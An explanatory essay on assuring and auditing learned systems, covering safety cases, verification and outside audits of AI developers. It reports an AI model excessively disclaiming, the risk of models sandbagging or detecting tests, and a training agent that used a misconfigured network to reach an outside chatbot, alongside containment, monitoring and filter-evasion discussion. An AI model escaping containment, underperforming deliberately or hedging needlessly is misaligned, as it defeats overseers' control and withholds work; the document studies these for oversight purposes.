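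A new company cannot rely on Waymo's record either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testing quickly exposes a system that crashes this often. But showing that a system is safe enough takes so long that much of the evidence has to come from public roads, after someone has already decided to allow the system there. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and uses its crash record as a check afterwards.

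### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/p formula ignores everything except the test, although engineers usually know something about a system beforehand. Bayesian methods let them express that knowledge as a probability and calculate how the test should change it. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers describe the earlier evidence. It counts as if the engineers had already seen a failures in b hours of running. After t₀ more hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

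((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An engineer with almost no prior opinion can set a to 1 and b to 0. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system then has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. If the engineer instead has earlier evidence equivalent to a million hours, and a is still 1, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,001,000 hours after the same test, but only 1,000 of those hours come from the test.

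The confidence that comes out of the calculation depends partly on what people assumed at the start. They have to state that assumption, and somebody then has to justify the million hours. A developer's good record gives only limited support. If a team has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, which is encouraging but far below what an aircraft needs.

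For learned systems, the most useful earlier evidence is often the previous version's record. If a carmaker's cars drove 200 million miles with the old weights, it could count a tenth of them, or 20 million, towards the new weights. This seems more sensible than counting all the old miles or none, but the choice of a tenth is a judgement, and a single bad update could show that it was far too generous.

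Littlewood and Strigini later put more emphasis on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults. They argued that careful development is better evidence for perfection than for any particular failure rate. This argument may suit a short braking program, but not a pedestrian detector, because everyone expects a detector to miss a pedestrian eventually.

The idea can still help when a simple program guards a learned one. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out the mathematics for two systems that must both fail before anyone is hurt. Suppose a network steers a warehouse vehicle towards an obstacle on one trip in 1,000, and engineers put the chance that the braking program contains any fault at one in 1,000. If both figures are right, and the scanner and brakes work, the chance of a collision on a given trip is at most one in a million. Testing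 can support the first figure, and reading the braking program's code can support the second.

### Proving something about every input

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range, instead of testing a sample. The pedestrian detector described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Its first neuron outputs (2 × height) − 2 and its second outputs speed − 3, with any negative result replaced by 0. The score is the first output minus the second, minus 1.

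Suppose the engineers want to prove that the detector recognises everyone between 1.6 and 2 metres tall who is moving at up to 3 metres per second. The first neuron's output must then be between 1.2 and 2, and the second's must be 0, so the score is between 0.2 and 1. Because the score is always positive, this proves the property for infinitely many combinations of height and speed. If they raise the top speed to 4 metres per second, the proof fails, because someone 1.6 metres tall running at that speed scores −0.8.

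Larger networks are much harder to verify because each neuron of this kind can be either on or at zero, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method that avoids checking most of these. They applied it to 45 experimental networks that advised drones how to avoid other aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved that, for inputs within stated ranges, the networks they checked would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found a network that broke a different rule.

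Later tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove something narrower, such as that no small change in brightness will alter the network's answer for a single photograph. This check could have exposed the fault in the driving network that turned towards a guardrail when its picture became slightly darker. It would not establish whether the same holds for other photographs, or whether the original answer was correct.

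A proof also applies to a mathematical description, not directly to the machine, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed. The drone networks might give the right advice for every distance in the range and still cause a collision if the sensor reported the wrong distance. Some proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

Above all, engineers have to write a property down before a tool can prove it. If they check only people at least 1.6 metres tall, they will get a valid proof for a detector that misses every small child. The proof will fail if they check everyone over a metre tall instead, and they will find the problem. They can write that rule because the tiny detector takes height and speed as inputs, but for a camera network they would have to write it in terms of millions of pixel values.

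## What does a safety case for a learned system argue?

Testing, proof and code review each support part of the decision to put a system into use, but someone still has to judge whether together they are enough. A safety case is a document that supports that judgement with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers can write a safety case for a system whose code nobody can interpret, but the argument then has to rest on evidence other than the code.

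### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died.

At the time of the Piper Alpha fire, offshore companies had to follow detailed rules, and government inspectors checked whether they did. An inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire and missed obvious weaknesses in how it managed safety. In 1990 Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring each company to show the regulator, in a safety case, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. This became law in 1992. The British nuclear industry already used similar documents, and railways and the armed forces adopted them too.

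A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. For example, an engineer might claim that a vehicle can stop within 1.4 metres, and offer measurements from 200 test stops as evidence. The engineer then has to give the reasoning, which is why 200 stops on a clean floor with new tyres are a good guide to stopping on a dusty floor with worn ones. Writers often leave this reasoning out because it seems obvious, but it is often the weakest part of the case.

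### An argument for a braking program

The warehouse vehicle described earlier has a short hand-written program that applies the brakes when the laser scanner detects an object within 3.3 metres, which leaves enough room to stop before reaching someone who is approaching on foot. The main claim of its safety case is that the vehicle will not run into a person walking towards it in this warehouse. The engineers could support this claim with six smaller ones.

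| Claim | Evidence | Does it rest on the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know how the vehicle could hit someone | A hazard analysis and accident records | No |
| 3.3 metres is enough room | Measurements of the brakes and of walking speeds | No |
| The program brakes whenever the scanner reports an object within 3.3 metres | A requirement traced to the code, and tests at a few distances | Yes |
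| Nothing else in the program can release the brakes | A review that found no code without a requirement | Yes |
| The scanner and brakes rarely fail | Failure records and an inspection plan | No |
| If the program fails, engineers can find the fault and correct it | Stored sensor readings and readable code | Yes |

In the third row, the claim covers every distance, though the engineers might have tested the program only with objects at 3.2 and 3.4 metres. They can generalise from those tests because they have read the code and seen that it makes a single comparison with 3.3. The premise supplies the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim. It does not support the first claim, because even with a perfect program the vehicle could hit someone if nobody had thought of a load hanging above the scanner's beam.

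### The same argument for a learned detector

Suppose the company adds a camera and a neural network that recognises people, so that the vehicle no longer has to stop 3.3 metres from every shelf. The vehicle now brakes at 3.3 metres for people and at 1.5 metres for everything else. If the network misses someone walking towards the vehicle, the brakes come on too late, and the vehicle hits that person at about 1.5 metres per second.

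In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a six-stage method for making safety arguments about such components. Applying it to the warehouse detector might produce these claims.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vehicle needs the network to recognise people before they are within 3.3 metres | The vehicle's hazard analysis |
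| Safety requirements | Missing one approaching person in 1,000 is acceptable | An analysis of how often a miss would injure someone |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts by posture, clothing and lighting, and checks on the labels |
| Learning | The team chose a suitable network and training method | A log of its choices and early test results |
| Verification | The trained network meets the requirements | Tests on images the training team has never seen |
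| Deployment | The network still meets them in the vehicle, and staff will notice if it stops doing so | Warehouse trials and a plan for monitoring |

Writing the argument down can expose a bad requirement. If the company's vehicles meet people 500 times a day, a limit of one miss in 1,000 allows a miss every two days. Most of those people would step aside, but the company has to either claim that in the safety case and find evidence for it, or ask for a better detector.

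The test is feasible, since about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss would support the figure with 95% confidence. But the engineers cannot show by reading the code that the result will hold for next year's workers, so they have to argue that the test images represent the people in the warehouse. If none of the images shows someone kneeling to read a label, even a perfect result does not cover kneeling workers.

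The claim that nothing else in the program can release the brakes has no real equivalent for the network. A reviewer can look for code that no requirement calls for, but can't check the network's weights this way. The engineers can test unusual cases and keep the scanner's 1.5-metre rule as a backstop. The backstop makes it less dangerous for the network to miss a person, but it doesn't show that misses are rare.

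Staff rely much more on monitoring to find and correct faults. The scanner still detects a person whom the network has missed, so the vehicle can save the picture whenever the scanner finds a moving object and the network reports nobody. Staff can then check the pictures, count the misses and retrain the network, but they have to repeat the verification stage for the new weights. The premise still supports the claims about the braking program and the code that runs the network.

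AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It specifies what engineers should argue, but not how many pictures of kneeling workers are enough. Markus Borg and colleagues applied the whole method to a car's emergency brake in 2022 and published the result. But their demonstration ran only in a simulator, under a narrow set of road conditions, and it needed a second learned component to reject images unlike those in the training data.

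### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He described many safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, written to argue that a system is safe rather than to find out what could make it unsafe.

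The Nimrod's dangers did not involve machine learning, but the same thing could easily happen with a learned system. A team that believes in its detector can produce thousands of successful test results in an afternoon and feel sure that it is safe. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She preferred that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, and noted that hardly anyone had checked whether safety cases work better than other methods.

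It is sensible to have somebody independent challenge the argument, but a reviewer helps only if they have the time, the knowledge and some reason to object. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which indicated its support without having read BAE's reports.

Another reply is to write the objections, which specialists call "defeaters", into the safety case. Next to the claim that the warehouse detector recognises people in any posture, the engineers would write "unless they are kneeling", and the claim would stay open until somebody had tested that. This suits learned systems well because their failures usually come from cases that nobody considered, but it still depends on someone thinking of the kneeling worker.

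Engineers can also state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose the main claim needs five smaller ones, and the engineers are 95% sure of each. Their doubts could add up to 25%, so they can be sure of only 75% confidence in the whole argument. If the five doubts are independent, the figure is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Confidence figures such as 95% are usually judgements. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence and found that the methods could produce implausible answers. Stated confidence is probably more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to go ahead.

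Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to have the people who operate the system help write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", to remind the writers that they were looking for risks.

### UL 4600 and the UN rules for driverless vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, builds several of these replies into its requirements. It lists the subjects that a manufacturer's safety case must cover, along with many hazards and mistakes to consider, but does not set a crash rate or a test course. A manufacturer can dismiss some of these items but must give a reason. The lists help with cases nobody thought of, because they include mistakes that others have already made. Someone independent of the development team must also assess the safety case.

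The most useful idea in UL 4600 for learned systems is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim. If the warehouse company follows this voluntary standard and claims that its detector misses at most one person in 1,000, it has to keep counting misses after the vehicles enter service. If the rate rises to three in 1,000, the claim is false and the company has to act, even if nobody has been hurt.

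Governments have now agreed to a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle standards adopted rules built around a safety case for fully self-driving vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads. They also need an audited safety management system, evidence that their simulations are credible, a data recorder in each vehicle, and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use.

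The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. But nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers, so each manufacturer has to make an argument for how such a driver would behave.

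A report of a UN meeting in March, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes the rules as relying more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That is a reasonable choice for learned systems, because a company can train a network to do well on any course it knows about in advance. But officials in two countries might judge the same safety case differently. The UN is writing a guide to interpreting the rules, which may reduce such disagreements.

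There are two sets of rules because countries approve vehicles differently. Under UN Regulation No. 185, a government authority reviews the safety case before it approves the vehicle. Under a parallel Global Technical Regulation, each country can designate its own assessor and must write the rules into its own law. The United States falls under the second. Its road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had used its *Notice and Request for Comment* to seek public comments on the draft that would help decide the government's position.

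Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries then had six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Some reports in June had expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". According to an agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs, a new UN group planned to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss subjects including the safety-case rules and "end-to-end" systems. In an end-to-end system, one network handles everything from the camera image to the steering. There is no separate pedestrian detector,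 so a manufacturer could not write a separate safety argument for pedestrian detection.

### Three arguments for a general-purpose model

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, but people use a model like the one behind ChatGPT for almost anything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, therefore narrows the claim. It argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. In practice, a developer would argue that the risk of a few severe harms, such as major cyberattacks, is acceptable, and would not try to rule out every wrong answer.

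Also in 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments for use in a safety case. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even if it could.

That year, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped write a template for the argument from inability, using cyberattacks as the example. Testers first work out how a model might help an attacker, perhaps by enabling a beginner to break into a power company. They then choose easier tasks that the model would have to manage first, such as breaking into a small practice network. If the model fails these even with good tools, they conclude that it could not manage the real attack.

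This argument requires no knowledge of the model's weights, and it was convincing for early chatbots. But it works only if the model fails the test. Once the model can break into the practice network, the testers have to find a harder task that is still easier than the real attack, and eventually no such task exists. Failure also becomes harder to interpret as models improve, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the second possibility, known as sandbagging, as a subject for further research.

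OpenAI can no longer make this argument for some cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so it had to use the second argument.

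Suppose a company's filter catches each dangerous request with a probability of 10% and the company bans anyone it catches. If each request's chance of being caught is independent of the others, an attacker who needs 50 answers has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting them all. But an attacker who finds a wording that the filter never recognises will get all 50, so the company has to hire people to look for such wordings. In 2025 Clymer and researchers at the UK institute sketched a safety case based on how much effort these testers need. The company would use that to estimate how many real attackers would give up, and would update the estimate as new methods of attack appear.

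The argument that a model can be trusted is the hardest to support. The developer has to make a claim about what the model will do in situations no test has covered. The model may be able to recognise a test, and researchers cannot yet read its weights well enough to rule out a hidden tendency. The warehouse engineers can at least say what their detector is for and count how often it fails, but nobody has an equivalent count for a model that might misbehave only when it has an unusual opportunity.

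### OpenAI moves towards safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for them.

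Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the layers of safeguards the company uses from training to public release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

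OpenAI relies on different safeguards as the model moves towards the public.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in a sealed environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Anything customers want | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation |

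OpenAI accepts that, during research, it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm. Yet it relies on that behaviour more heavily in the later stages, when the model can reach more people and systems. This order is a little uncomfortable, because good behaviour is the weakest of the three arguments and a failure in the later stages could spread furthest. OpenAI does test the model's behaviour before each move and adds other protections, so it does not depend on trust alone.

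An incident on 20 September tested the safeguards for the research stage. An agent in training found a misconfigured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, so a claim that the agent could not reach the internet would have been false. A claim about monitoring would have been more accurate, because the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

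OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sealed environment. This is a good way to find defeaters, since the models may think of routes that the engineers missed, although all of the models could still miss the same route.

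OpenAI publishes less than a safety case would contain. It releases system cards for its leading models, which report the results of capability and safety tests. It also discloses failures of its safeguards where it considers this possible and appropriate, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. These documents are useful, but a list of test results does not explain why OpenAI thought they were good enough, which is the reasoning a critic would most want to examine.

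An internal safety group at OpenAI may check decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that trained the model, but neither group is as independent as the government authority that will review a driverless car's safety case under Regulation No. 185.

Even if a company published its full argument, outsiders could not confirm that the model it tested is the one they are using, or that its record of the tests is complete (Tang, 2026). In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, compares this with operating systems, where developers can publish a short digital fingerprint of each component for others to check. A fingerprint of a model's weights could show that a company had not replaced the model after writing its safety case, but readers would still have to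 judge whether the argument was good.

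## What can auditors of learned systems check?

An auditor is someone outside the team that built a system who checks the system or its developer against stated criteria. If a company used hand-written software to reject job applicants, an auditor could search the code for a rule about age or sex. A neural network that scores CVs contains no such rule, but an auditor can examine how the company develops and supervises the network, compare the scores that different groups of applicants get, or experiment on the network. A company can do well in one of these audits and badly in another.

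### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide who is responsible for what, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certification body checks compliance by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

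At the company that makes the CV network, the auditor might find a policy that staff must test every new version for bias, and ask for the reports on the last four versions. A missing report would be a finding. But the auditor does not normally test the network, and the standard does not specify how far women's scores may fall below men's. The company could hold a certificate even though its network marked women down, if its staff had followed a procedure that failed to detect the bias.

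A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. This should make it harder to get a certificate from an auditor who cannot tell a good bias test from a bad one, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system since January 2025. A year later, its staff had to correct the training that had taught Claude Mythos Preview to add excessive disclaimers. This was consistent with the certificate, because a management system is supposed to help staff catch and correct such problems. But nobody could have learned from the certificate that the model would behave this way.

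Auditors learn more about a procedure by trying to defeat it than by only reading about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Someone who had read only OpenAI's policies would have learned that it monitored its agents, but might not have looked for weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

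### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check the outputs of certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers that use these tools must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

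*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so this tool only just passes. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

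Comparing groups' selection rates suits learned systems because the auditor does not need to know how the tool chose applicants. But the ratio of those rates can mislead, and missing data is one of the main reasons. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 do not state their sex. Among the rest, the tool advances 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.84. Suppose the other 200 were 100 men, of whom 60 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 30 did. The true rates are then 52% for men and 39.6% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.76, below four-fifths. After allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

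For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top tenth may get a very different result. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the top 20 applicants are 15 men and 5 women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.33.

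Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

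The small number of audits found does not prove that employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgments, and employers decide for themselves whether their use is covered. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. In the reports they did find, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but that is not very reassuring, since an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

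The city did not do much better at finding violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, who reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies where city officials had found only one. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department responsible. The department could have consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, but had not. It has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

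Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law lets them decide whether they are covered. Much of the enforcement depends on complaints from applicants, who can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

### From queries to training records

An auditor who wants to know more than the average results needs access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, compares what auditors can do with different levels of access. Auditors with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read the outputs, while those with "white-box" access can also examine and experiment with the weights. The paper separately recommends access to the developer's records, such as training data, code and internal test results.

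An auditor can check a very simple model using queries alone. By sending made-up applications to the bank's three-weight loan classifier and halving the range each time, an auditor could find the minimum income for approval with a clean record to the nearest £100 in about ten tries. Ten more tries with one missed payment would show that it raises the minimum by about £14,400. The auditor would then know almost everything about how income and a missed payment affect a decision, without seeing any weights.

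The CV network accepts any text, so no number of queries will cover it. More access helps in different ways.

| Access | What an auditor of the CV network could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | How the network treats wording that nobody tried |
| Weights | Calculate which small changes to a CV move the score most, or retrain a copy to see whether it still has a tendency that training was meant to remove | Where the tendency came from, and whether others remain |
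| Training records | See whose past hiring decisions the network learned from, and what its developers rewarded | How the finished network behaves |

The Volkswagen diesel cars in the 2015 emissions scandal detected official tests and reduced their emissions only then. Outside researchers noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, and others later found the responsible routine in the cars' software. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test. An auditor could notice this by comparing the model's behaviour in different settings. But the auditor could not search for a routine that causes it, even with access to all the weights, because no engineer wrote one.

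Developers have good reason to be careful with a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit the risk, such as letting auditors run their experiments on the developer's computers. This protects the weights better than sending out copies, but the auditor depends on the developer's equipment and permission.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

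In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice a dangerous one. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny). They also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

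*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It had extensive access to records instead. That was reasonable for a question about the pace of research, but it would not be enough for an audit of whether those models were safe.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed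 that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (Brinsa). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

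Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, and publishing methods for faster AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. The weakness is that Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where they are trusting METR's judgment. A government body or a second evaluator could read the full version without anyone publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

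Access to the private risk report made it possible to check a claim in the public version. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that its researchers were working much faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa). The public statement was consistent with the estimate but would have misled readers.

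In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

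An earlier review was harsher about the evidence. In February, Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Auditors can usefully assess a company's argument separately from its conclusion, since a poor argument can have a correct conclusion.

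### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed with it, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the public companies they audited. It also created a board to inspect those auditors, but there is no equivalent board for AI evaluators.

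METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although the companies give it free use of their models. Its other ties to them are mostly personal. METR disclosed that one member of its team assessing Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The lack of authority seems the most serious problem, because METR can disclose its social ties, but disclosure does not help if a company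 ends its access. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic has since gone further by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This comparison makes the current arrangement look better than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

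Several people have proposed a more formal auditing system. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies. It proposes four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing like today's to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. A scale like this would help readers distinguish an evaluation based on a week of queries from one based on a year inside the company, since both are now called "third-party evaluation".

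Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing AI before the science can support it. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. An accountant can check a company's figures against agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra is right that auditors therefore cannot yet give a simple pass or fail. But evaluators can check narrower claims, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer.

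### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend heavily on employees who can explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

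Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company needs confidentiality rules even with an evaluator it trusts, but an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The company and its evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which staff may speak freely and about what.

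California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The Act does not list private evaluators, such as METR, among those recipients.

### Should a certificate protect a company from lawsuits?

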